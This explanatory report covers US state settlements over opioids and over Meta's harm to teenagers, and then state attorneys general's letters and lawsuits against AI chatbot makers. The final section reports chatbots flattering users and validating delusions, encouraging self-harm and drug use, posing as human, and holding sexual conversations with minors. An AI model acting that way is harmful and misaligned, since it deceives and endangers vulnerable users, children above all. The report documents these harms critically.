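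Some attorneys general thought these claims belonged to them. In 2019 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked an appeals court to stop the first federal opioid trial, in a case that two Ohio counties had brought. He believed only the state could sue for harm to the whole public. The court refused, and several companies settled with the counties for $260 million just before the trial.

The companies needed both states and local governments to settle, because a release from a state would give them little protection if its cities kept suing. So they agreed to pay a state more if its local governments joined. In July 2021 the three largest drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson announced settlements worth up to $26 billion. Forty-six states joined the distributors' agreement, and the other four made separate deals. Each state then took the agreement to its own courts. Michigan's version, National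 Opioid Settlement's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), attaches the whole national text.

The big pharmacy chains took longer to settle. In November 2021, a federal jury found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had created a public nuisance in two other Ohio counties, the first such verdict over dispensing painkillers, according to Southwestern Law School (2022). The chains announced national settlements about a year later. The table's terms for manufacturers and pharmacies come from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and Medical Xpress (2023).

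| Companies | Maximum payment, roughly | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) | $21 billion | Limits on pharmacies' orders, a shared data clearinghouse and an outside monitor |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | No opioid sales for ten years |
| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | $14 billion | Checks for warning signs in prescriptions, audits and site visits |
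| Purdue and the Sackler family | $7.4 billion | No opioid marketing by Purdue's successor, and a permanent ban on the Sacklers selling opioids in the US |

Johnson & Johnson had already stopped selling opioids in the United States, so its ban cost the company little.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which paused the lawsuits against it. Its owners, the Sackler family, offered up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from further opioid suits. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the deal by five votes to four. The majority held that a bankruptcy court could not shield the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from suits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims.

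The ruling improved the states' position. Under the new settlement, the Sackler family will pay up to $7 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that creditors can keep their right to sue the Sacklers if they accept a smaller payment. Individual victims will share up to $865 million.

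The settlement took effect on May 1, 2026, and Purdue ceased to exist. Its business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a nonprofit foundation. Knoa can sell opioids but not market them, and an independent monitor watches for diversion of legal drugs into illegal use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026) reports that Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents.

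### How a distributor blocks an order

The most detailed conduct terms bind the three distributors, which together handle about 90% of the country's prescription drugs. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), an exhibit to their agreement, sets out these terms, most of which last ten years. The states barred sales staff from any part in the decision, whereas in 2007 they had relied on Purdue's sales staff to find the problem.

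1. The distributor's compliance staff set a threshold, which is the most of a given drug family that a pharmacy can buy in a period. They mostly use a statistical model that considers the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of other pharmacies in the area.
2. The distributor compares each order with the threshold. Suppose a pharmacy has a limit of 5,000 oxycodone pills a month and has already bought 4,800. An order for another 500 would put it over.
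3. The distributor normally blocks that order and reports it to any state that wants such reports. It has to give a specific reason, and "order is of unusual size" is not enough by itself.
4. The pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold. Before agreeing, the distributor has to find out why the pharmacy needs it and review three months of the pharmacy's data.

Distributors are not allowed to tell a pharmacy its threshold, warn it that it is getting close or suggest that it ask for a higher one. The secrecy makes it harder for a dishonest pharmacy to order just under the limit, but it also stops honest pharmacies from planning ahead.

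Distributors must also look for other warning signs, including fast growth in orders for controlled substances, patients who live far away, a high share of cash payments, and five or fewer prescribers accounting for more than half of the riskiest prescriptions. If a distributor can't explain such signs at a new pharmacy, it must not start selling controlled substances there.

An outside monitor checks a sample of each distributor's files every year, including orders over the threshold that the company shipped anyway. Each distributor normally pays up to $1 million a year for this. The monitor sends its reports to the companies and to a committee of six attorney general offices, but the terms don't require anyone to publish them. A state that suspects a violation usually has to go through the committee and the monitor before it can sue, which gives the company time to fix the problem.

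The monitor serves for only five years, half as long as the duties it checks remain in force. Its role in enforcement then ends unless the states and companies agree on a replacement process.

### The data clearinghouse

A pharmacy can buy from several distributors, and each distributor sees only its own sales. A pharmacy that wanted 15,000 pills could order 5,000 from each of the three without looking unusual to any of them. The clearinghouse is supposed to fix this by combining the distributors' records.

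The database should record the product, date, quantity and pharmacy for every prescription drug sale by the three companies, whether or not the drug is a controlled substance. It should also list pharmacies that a distributor has cut off over concerns about diversion. A distributor could then see a pharmacy's total purchases without learning which competitor made each sale. State officials could search it freely.

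The plan also calls for data from pharmacies on the prescriptions they fill, if privacy law allows. These records would include a patient ID and zip code, the drug, the method of payment and the prescriber's name. In a later phase the clearinghouse itself could set thresholds and tell distributors which orders to hold, but any distributor can refuse to take part in that phase.

The distributors' basic contribution over ten years is

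2 × $7.5 million + 8 × $3 million = $39 million,

which is less than 0.2% of what they are paying in total.

It's unclear whether the clearinghouse is operating today. National Opioid Settlement (2022) published a request for bids in May 2022, and the agreement's timetable implied a working system by about the end of 2023. In a presentation to California's pharmacy board, Cardinal Health (2024) listed "establishing" a clearinghouse among its obligations. A page on McKesson's website still described it in the future tense in August 2026. Companies don't always update their websites, but there should be more public evidence by now if a national database this important were running.

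### Patients who couldn't get their medicine

Many of the thresholds' reported effects are bad. The thresholds apply to all controlled substances, so they also cover drugs for anxiety and attention disorders. They affected tens of thousands of orders, and some patients could not get their medicines, according to NCJA's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

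The most troubling case is buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction but is itself an opioid. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025) names distributors' thresholds as a key barrier to getting it. The settlement has probably made it harder for some people to recover from addiction, and a patient who misses treatment may go back to street drugs and die. The agreement's drafters saw some of this risk and told distributors to consider access to addiction medicines before adding to the list of most-diverted drugs. But they also classed buprenorphine as a high-risk formulation when it doesn't contain naloxone, an ingredient that discourages injection.

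When a pharmacy's order exceeds the threshold, the agreement requires the distributor to block only that order. The distributor has to consider wider evidence, such as repeated suspicious orders, before cutting off the pharmacy. A public comment to the California State Board of Pharmacy overstates the rule when it says that one such order forces the distributor to stop shipping all controlled substances to that pharmacy. Distributors still have reason to be strict, because they risk another lawsuit if they ship too much and usually only complaints if they ship too little.

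In a Chain Drug Review article, the distributors' trade group accepts that thresholds can be hard on pharmacies and patients, and complains that the DEA has given limited guidance on what makes an order suspicious. None of these sources includes a count of the patients who went without treatment or the pills that the thresholds kept off the illegal market, so the net effect is unknown.

### Rules for spending the money

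After states spent only a few percent of the tobacco settlement money on reducing smoking, the attorneys general wrote spending rules into the opioid agreements. At least 85% of the money from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson must go to opioid remediation, meaning treatment, prevention and other efforts to repair the damage. An exhibit lists approved uses, starting with nine "core strategies", but the list is long and leaves plenty of room for interpretation. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) describes the agreements' suggestions as loose and their oversight as weak.

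The best record of the results is a database that KFF Health News built with Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof. State and local governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion in 2025, out of roughly $60 billion in settlement money expected over nearly two decades. *Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash* (Pattani, 2026) reports that large amounts went to treatment and recovery housing. But Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting, Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras, and a West Virginia county spent $36,200 on a pickleball court.

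These examples are embarrassing, but they total less than 0.01% of the year's spending, and decisions about the larger shares matter more. Programs that supply clean syringes and programs for babies exposed to drugs in the womb each got under 1%, although both are core strategies. Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20% of its money, and *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) found that millions of dollars went to police equipment and technology.

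Governments can also use the money to pay for services they already funded, then spend the savings on something else. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a fight over this in Washington, D.C. The money may be going to an approved use, but people with addictions don't get any more help than before. Even so, the rules have probably worked better than having none, as in the tobacco settlement.

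### Courts narrow public nuisance

Many of the opioid suits relied on public nuisance, a theory that two state supreme courts have since rejected. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The state's supreme court voted 5–1 to throw out the judgment in November 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product, partly because the company did not control the pills after selling them.

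Malcolm (2021), in *Using Public Nuisance Law to "Solve" the Opioid Crisis*, welcomes the ruling and argues that legislatures should deal with the crisis. He describes the defendants in such cases as companies that followed the law, which is too generous to some of them. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes twice, and in 2017 McKesson paid $150 million to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders.

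Ohio's supreme court ruled on narrower grounds in December 2024, holding that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. The ruling ended the two counties' case against the pharmacy chains, including a $650 million award. But the verdict had already helped bring about the chains' national settlements, which they agreed to while it still stood.

Courts have disagreed about whether public nuisance law can be used against a product. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a nuisance suit by Huntington, West Virginia, and its county against the three distributors. Whether a state can bring such a claim therefore depends heavily on where it sues, which also matters for the newer claims against AI companies.

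### What Washington did

Congress passed a major opioid law, the SUPPORT Act, in October 2018, almost three years before the $26 billion settlements. Much of it expanded addiction treatment. It also raised the maximum civil fine for failing to report a suspicious order from $10,000 to $100,000 and required the DEA to share more data with distributors. The DEA (2019) then released a tool that shows a distributor how much of a drug a pharmacy has bought from other distributors, without naming those distributors. The tool does part of the job that the states later gave the clearinghouse.

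The lawsuits contributed indirectly to the law. West Virginia's attorney general sued distributors in 2012. Eric Eyre, a reporter in Charleston, obtained federal shipping records from that office and showed in 2016 that distributors had sent 780 million pain pills to the state in six years. A House committee opened an investigation the next year, and its work informed the parts of the act on suspicious orders. But opioids were killing nearly 50,000 people a year, and Congress would probably have passed an opioid law anyway.

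Federal agencies had also started to act on their own. The FDA strengthened the warnings on fast-acting opioids in 2016, and the DEA began cutting the amount of opioids that manufacturers could produce. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 40% between 2012 and 2020, before the distributors' new duties began, so the settlements could not have caused that decline.

Engstrom and Rabin identify several differences between opioids and tobacco that help explain why the opioid settlements did less to reduce harm. People who can't get pills may turn to heroin or fentanyl, which are more dangerous, while smokers have no comparable street drug. Opioids also have a medical use, so the aim can't be to eliminate them, and any limit risks hurting patients in pain. Finally, the tobacco settlement worked mainly by making cigarettes more expensive, but higher prices would do less to reduce opioid use because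 insurance pays for most prescriptions and addiction makes people less sensitive to price.

The fourth difference is in how the lawsuits affected regulation. Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits complement regulation and can sometimes prompt more of it. The opioid lawsuits mostly complemented it. The states turned a vague federal duty to spot suspicious orders into a detailed standard that three companies must follow nationwide, but smaller distributors do not have to follow it.

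The states also collected far more money than the federal government did from the same pharmacy chains. Walmart paid $50 million in August 2026 to end the Justice Department's opioid suit, according to Law360's *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*, while its settlement with states and local governments was about $3.1 billion. CVS agreed in October to pay the department $315 million, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026), while its state and local settlement was about $5 billion.

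## What did the states win from Meta, and does it bind Meta's rivals?

The opioid settlements covered most drug distribution through just three companies. Social media is harder to cover this way because teenagers use TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat as well as Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 most states settled with Meta over harm to young users of its two platforms. The resulting judgment binds only Meta, but the states would receive about $5 billion more under it if Meta's rivals accept similar limits and the largest of them also pay.

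### From investigation to judgment

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of the social media industry that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. The states concluded that Meta had designed Instagram to addict children and that its internal documents recorded the harm to their mental health.

On October 24, 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court. Florida filed its own federal lawsuit, and seven other states and the District of Columbia sued in their local courts, according to a list from the South Dakota Attorney General. The joint lawsuit accused Meta of violating state consumer protection laws by misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms, and of violating COPPA by collecting data from children under 13. Meta replied that its actions had been reasonable and lawful, and the two sides negotiated for more than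 two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

New Mexico sued alone and got to trial first. Its victories at trial, worth $942 million in total, probably strengthened the other states' position, because Meta could no longer assume that a jury would side with it.

The joint trial opened on August 18, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California. Eight days later the parties announced a settlement, and she entered it as a final judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). By then 29 states were still plaintiffs in that case. The other states in the deal need their own judgments, and PPC Land reports that none of them gets money until it has one.

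A judge reviewing such an agreement asks whether it is fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal in a day, which was less hasty than it sounds because she had overseen the wider litigation since 2022. But the quick approval gave parents, teenagers and rival companies no time to object.

### How much Meta is paying

News reports gave different totals for the settlement, mainly because some included Texas and some included money that Meta may never have to pay.

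| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $12.2 billion | Guaranteed payments to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Up to $17.1 billion | The same group, if Meta's rivals meet certain conditions |
| More than $1 billion | Texas, which settled separately |
| About $18 billion | The maximum for everyone, including Texas |

The last three figures come from JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). News From The States divides the money into $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, which total $18 billion and so seem to include Texas.

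Texas, New Mexico and Florida are the only states outside the deal. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the states in the deal of settling for "peanuts".

Uthmeier has a point about the size of the payments. Meta will pay over ten years, so the guaranteed money averages about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Meta's $62 billion profit in 2024. California's guaranteed share is about $39 per resident, while New Mexico won about $440 per resident in its child safety case. According to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case. That is more than the 47 states could receive in total.

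But a state that wins a judgment may not collect the full amount. Oklahoma lost its whole opioid award on appeal, and New Mexico's awards may shrink too, especially the largest one. The states that settled get their money on a fixed schedule, with the first installment due by September 26, 2026, and another every January from 2027.

The settlement may also cost Meta less than the totals suggest. Companies usually can't deduct penalties they pay to a government from their taxable income, but they can deduct restitution. PPC Land reports that the states must identify at least half of the money as restitution and similar payments. If Meta can deduct half of the guaranteed amount at the 21% federal corporate rate, it saves about

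$12.2 billion × 0.5 × 0.21 ≈ $1.3 billion.

The spending rules look looser than those for the opioid money. The Meta judgment lists permitted uses, such as expanding the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but doesn't require any of them. California's share is earmarked for young people's mental health and other harms linked to social media, though the state's legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

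### What changes for teenagers

The main change is a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Meta must also block them from its apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). By default, teenagers will get no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year.

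Meta must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has and ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can choose a feed that doesn't use their personal data to select posts. Meta must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. It also may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, calls the new commitments an improvement but says most of them match what a growing number of states already require by law. Many also overlap with Teen Accounts, the protections that Meta introduced in 2024 and that EPIC considers inadequate.

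That criticism is fair, but the court order does add protections. Meta could have weakened Teen Accounts whenever it liked, but it would be in contempt of court if it weakened these terms. State laws on social media also face free-speech challenges, which a company can't easily bring against terms it agreed to. The default time limit goes further than a reminder to take a break, because a teenager can't dismiss it.

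### Working out who is a teenager

These limits work only if Meta knows which users are under 18, a problem the 2009 task force could not solve. Meta must now use age assurance, which includes estimating users' ages as well as verifying them. The judgment sets maximum error rates that vary by age group and method. Varying them by age makes sense because a 10-year-old is much easier to tell from an adult than a 17-year-old is.

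If Meta mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager escapes the limits, and if it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses access at midnight and has to prove their age to get it back. A stricter system usually misses fewer teenagers but wrongly restricts more adults. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If Meta had 10 million teenage users and mistook 5% of them for adults (both numbers are illustrative), half a million teenagers would have no time limit.

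The states wanted Meta to build a model that recognizes children under 13, who aren't supposed to be on its platforms. Building it could have broken the law, because the model needs data about young children and COPPA restricts collecting that data without a parent's permission. The settling states therefore gave up certain COPPA claims over the data Meta needs for the model, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta's promise to build it depends on that release. The Federal Trade Commission also enforces COPPA and did not sign the settlement, so Meta still faces some legal risk.

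Meta generally can't keep the data it uses for age assurance after it has worked out the user's age. It can keep the result and the age or birth date the user gave, and the judgment allows some other exceptions.

### The auditor and the limits on enforcement

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor gets broad access to the company's information, reports regularly and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The judgment also sets out a process for correcting any failures the auditor finds. According to EPIC, the judgment lasts ten years but the audits last only five. The opioid distributors' settlement has the same gap.

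Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and critic of the company, told Tech Policy Press that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents could not then judge for themselves how likely the platform is to put their child in contact with dangerous strangers. But the judgment requires public executive summaries, so parents will get some information, though probably not the underlying data.

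Béjar's more serious objection is that the settlement specifies what Meta must do but doesn't require that fewer young people come to harm. He wants someone outside the company to measure that harm. The limits on age-assurance errors do require a result, but only in how accurately Meta identifies teenagers. Purdue's 2007 settlement had a similar weakness, since it set no target for reducing abuse of the drug.

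Only the states can enforce the judgment. If Meta fails to apply the time limit to a child's account, the parents can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement. Under its terms, the judgment also doesn't create a standard of care, the level of caution that the law expects from a reasonable company. Families and school districts are suing social media companies in the same federal litigation, and their lawyers would have liked to cite Meta's agreement as evidence that any reasonable company sets a two-hour limit.

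This clause is meant to keep the settlement from becoming a guide to reasonable conduct the way the data-breach settlements did. A legislature can still copy the terms into a law.

### How the settlement tries to reach Meta's rivals

The judgment ties Meta's future duties and payments to what it calls "Industry-Wide Adoption". It works as follows:

1. Snap, TikTok and YouTube, which the judgment calls "Core Industry Members", all have to adopt similar limits. A new social media service can also come under this condition if it qualifies, but a product whose main function is AI chat cannot.
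2. A company can adopt the limits by settling with the states, by obeying a law that requires them, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an audit confirm it.
3. Once the companies have done this, Meta's default time limit drops from two hours a day to one. The night block grows from six hours to nine, running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
4. The states get the rest of Meta's money only if TikTok and YouTube also each pay the states about $5.3 billion, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*.

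ComplexDiscovery explains that the payment condition covers only Core Industry Members with annual profits above $10 billion, which is probably why some reports on the settlement mention only TikTok and YouTube. Snap's annual profits have never come close to that amount.

California is guaranteed about $154 million a year for ten years, or $1.5 billion, and could receive up to $2.1 billion if the conditions are met. (PPC Land puts the maximum at just under $2.2 billion.) If Congress required every large platform to set a one-hour limit and follow the other terms, California's teenagers would get the tighter rules. But the state would probably still receive only $1.5 billion, because such a law wouldn't make TikTok or YouTube pay the states. The states therefore have a financial reason to prefer settlements to a federal law.

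Now suppose that both companies settle and pay $5.3 billion each. California would get the extra $0.6 billion from Meta, plus a share of its rivals' money. Its share of Meta's guaranteed payments is $1.54 billion out of $12.2 billion, or about 12.6%. If the states divided the new money in the same way, California would receive

2 × 12.6% × $5.3 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

from TikTok and YouTube. That is about twice as much as Meta's bonus, so California would have a strong reason to pursue these companies even without it.

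The bonus may have more effect on what the states will accept. If TikTok offered $4 billion, a state might normally be glad to take it. Under the Meta judgment, though, accepting could cost the states nearly $5 billion from Meta, so they have a reason to hold out for more. The clause makes it harder for Meta's rivals to settle cheaply, but it could also prevent a settlement that would protect teenagers sooner.

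Gonzalez Rogers approved the judgment but expressed doubt about these conditional payments. To meet the conditions, all three rivals have to change their products, and two of them have to pay billions of dollars to help trigger a payment by a competitor. Any one of them can hold up the whole arrangement by refusing.

Excluding AI chat products makes the conditions slightly easier to meet, because a chatbot company can't block the payments by refusing to join. But it also leaves chatbots out of the arrangement. If teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram start talking to a chatbot instead, the Meta settlement would not limit their time there unless the chatbot is part of an app it covers.

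### What the rivals have done

On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter asking TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. Neither company responded to a request for comment from Fortune (2026). Bell (2026) thought the deal could force YouTube, TikTok and Snap to redesign their apps.

TikTok was the first of Meta's rivals to settle. Its September agreement with Alabama uses some of the same language as the Meta agreement, but Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company.

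Alabama has about 1.5% of the country's population, so the full $300 million is a generous offer. At that rate, settling with every state would cost TikTok about $20 billion, which it probably doesn't intend to pay. The company seems to be rewarding Alabama for going first and giving it a reason to recruit other states.

The two settlements may give Alabama conflicting incentives. It also signed the Meta agreement, so it stands to gain if TikTok accepts limits like Meta's. But TikTok owes Alabama a second payment if other states settle with the company, and they may well settle for the weaker terms. If those terms don't count as "Industry-Wide Adoption", Alabama could collect the rest of its money from TikTok while helping to prevent the final payments from Meta.

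Texas's own case against TikTok was scheduled for trial in the fall of 2026. YouTube and Snap do not appear to have agreed to similar terms by early December, although either could be negotiating privately. The Meta settlement has therefore created something close to a national standard for Facebook and Instagram, but not for social media as a whole.

The release from COPPA claims gives rivals one reason to settle instead of changing their apps voluntarily. A company that wants to build its own model for finding young children faces the same legal problem Meta did. Adopting Meta's limits voluntarily would count toward the industry-wide condition, but it wouldn't protect the company from a state lawsuit over the children's data it used.

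### Should a company pay states to go after its competitors?

Keller, who studies internet law, calls the conditional payments a "bounty" that a company pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and reports finding no precedent. The tobacco settlement comes fairly close, because it also gave states a financial reason to deal with the defendants' competitors. But it relied on escrow laws that legislatures had to pass in public, while the Meta agreement can work through private settlements.

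Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that the limits need to cover the whole industry because teenagers who run out of time on one app "simply move to another". In the same article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, Calvert suggests a more self-interested motive. If TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, made the same changes, Meta would no longer be at a disadvantage as the only large platform with strict limits.

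Both explanations can be true, and both depend on how easily teenagers switch apps. If they switch easily, a limit on Instagram alone does little for their health and sends Meta's users to its competitors. Meta's argument may be right even though it serves Meta's interests. But Meta would benefit from industry-wide limits even if they didn't help teenagers, which is a reason to check whether they do. Under such limits, a teenager allowed an hour on each of four platforms could still spend four hours a day on social media.

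More broadly, Keller worries that settlements let governments obtain rules that courts might strike down on free-speech grounds if a legislature passed them. The companies agree to the rules, so they have little reason to challenge them, and the teenagers whose access the rules restrict take no part in the negotiations. The parties' joint motion describes their talks as difficult and at arm's length, with experienced lawyers and technical experts on both sides. That is a good answer to the charge that the states and Meta colluded, but it doesn't address the interests of people who were not part of the talks.

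Many of the attorneys general would probably agree that this wasn't the ideal way to make rules for the internet. The Dakota Scout's report on South Dakota's share quotes the complaint that this was "an issue Washington should have dealt with". Keller also blames Congress's inaction for the states' piecemeal efforts. The settlement doesn't make it easier for Congress to act, and the payment condition gives 47 states a reason to want TikTok and YouTube to settle first.

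## What are attorneys general demanding over psychological harm from AI chatbots?

The Meta settlement leaves out products whose main function is AI chat, so the states have had to deal with chatbots separately. Attorneys general first sent the industry two letters in 2025, the second making sixteen demands. In 2026 they started suing. Kentucky sued Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters and imitations of famous ones. At least ten other states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harm to its users.

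### The alleged harms

The most serious allegation is that chatbots encourage people to harm themselves. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" before he died. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible.

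State attorneys general (2025) cited both deaths in a December 2025 letter. They also cited the case of a 56-year-old Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, which news reports linked to ChatGPT. They allege that in many such incidents a chatbot encouraged the user's delusions or assured the user that they weren't delusions. In one reply they quote, the chatbot reassured the user that crazy people don't ask whether they are crazy.

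The states also accuse chatbot companies of making users emotionally dependent by letting chatbots pose as people. A 76-year-old man from New Jersey died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The December letter also cites tests by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, in which Character.AI chatbots claimed to be human and to feel abandoned. The testers were adults using accounts registered to children, so the results show what the chatbots could send to a child but not how often real children received such messages.

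The earlier letter, from August 2025, dealt mainly with sexual conversations with minors. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal policy allowed chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", and the attorneys general wrote that the policy covered children as young as eight. Meta told Reuters it had removed those passages.

Some of the incidents aren't psychological, such as a case of bromide poisoning that doctors connected to a chatbot's advice. Most of the accounts come from news reports and private lawsuits, and the states would still have to prove in court that a chatbot caused the harm.

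### The August warning

Forty-four attorneys general, from 42 states and two territories, signed the letter of August 25, 2025, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published. It went to thirteen addressees, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. (Two of the thirteen were Luka and Replika, although Replika is Luka's own product.)

The letter contains few specifics. The attorneys general told the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" and called "Don't hurt kids" an easy rule to follow. They set no deadline, and NAAG acknowledged that they proposed no particular enforcement action. They explained that they were writing so early because governments had been too slow to act on social media, and they did not intend to repeat the mistake.

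A letter like this can still be useful in court, because a chief executive who has received a warning from 44 attorneys general will find it harder to claim ignorance. Florida, for example, can collect civil penalties only for willful violations, meaning those a company knew or should have known were unfair or deceptive, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

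Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment from 404 Media (2025), though Replika did.

### Sixteen demands

The December letter is much more detailed. Attorneys general from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed it, led by two Democrats (Massachusetts and New Jersey) and two Republicans (Pennsylvania and West Virginia). Connecticut Attorney General William Tong called it the consensus of "nearly every attorney general" in his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). That slightly overstates the support, because neither California nor Texas signed. That August, Texas had accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental-health claims, and it seems to have preferred to work alone.

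The letter is about two kinds of output. One is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to seek the user's approval, for example by flattering them or validating their doubts and anger. The attorneys general blame part of it on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they liked. People often like being agreed with, so the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in spring 2025 because it was sycophantic, and later acknowledged that such behavior could affect users' mental health.

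"Delusional output" covers any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including output that makes the chatbot seem human. This would include a wrong date for a battle, and might include a phrase such as "I'm happy to help."

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to sixteen changes. The table groups the main ones.

| Area | What the attorneys general asked for |
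|---|---|
| Testing before release | Safety tests for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs, with the results published before launch |
| Warnings | A permanent warning on the screen where people type, and direct notice to users who have received potentially harmful outputs |
| Incident reporting | A public log of incidents and fixes, and published response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs |
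| Recall | Withdrawal of a chatbot if the company can't stop its dangerous outputs |
| Outside audits | Independent audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can read, and freedom for outside researchers to test models before release and publish what they find |
| Staff incentives | Named executives responsible for safety, performance measures tied to safety, and protection for employees who raise concerns |
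| Children | No replies that encourage self-harm, violence, drug use, grooming or secrecy from parents, and conversations suited to the user's age |

Companies would also have to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions. The opioid distributors accepted a similar rule when they agreed to keep sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders. Each AI company would have to publish a policy on whether and when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals to a worrying conversation.

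Some of these demands would be hard to carry out as written. A company is supposed to publish the specific changes it makes to its training data and testing when it detects sycophantic and delusional outputs. Under the letter's definition, that could apply every time someone catches a factual error. A company can recall a chatbot that runs on its own computers by switching back to an older model, but it can't recall models that people have already downloaded, including several that Meta had released.

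The letter created no new legal duty, and the attorneys general warned only that failing to act "may violate" existing laws. They asked companies to reply by email and meet with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Any answers therefore went to the states privately. No company appears to have publicly accepted all the demands.

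### Kentucky sues Character.AI

Kentucky signed the December letter. On January 8, 2026, eight days before the letter's deadline, the state sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind from a state.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company called child safety a top priority while its chatbots encouraged suicide, isolation and drug use and had sexual conversations with minors. Some of the chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves psychologists or therapists and gave minors mental health advice.

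Kentucky is suing the founders personally because of what it says they knew. Both worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google declined to release because of safety concerns, before leaving to start their own company. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer recalled wanting to "launch as fast as we can". This is good evidence that they were in a hurry, but weaker evidence that they expected children to be harmed.

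Kentucky's suit has five counts, which allege deceptive and unfair practices, unfair use of children's data, violations of two sets of state privacy protections, and unjust enrichment. Mississippi built its tobacco case on unjust enrichment to recover the state's medical costs, while Kentucky wants Character.AI's profits from minors' data and subscriptions. Kentucky also wants $2,000 for each willful violation and an order against further deception. It doesn't ask for any particular design, age check or warning, so those details would depend on a judge or a later settlement.

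The state's outside lawyers come from Motley Rice, which grew out of a firm that represented many states against the tobacco companies.

### What Character.AI changed

In October 2025, before Kentucky sued, Character.AI announced its biggest change: it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It also introduced a system for sorting users by age. The company said this set "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety". Lawyers for families suing the company had doubts about how it would work in practice and worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they had become attached to.

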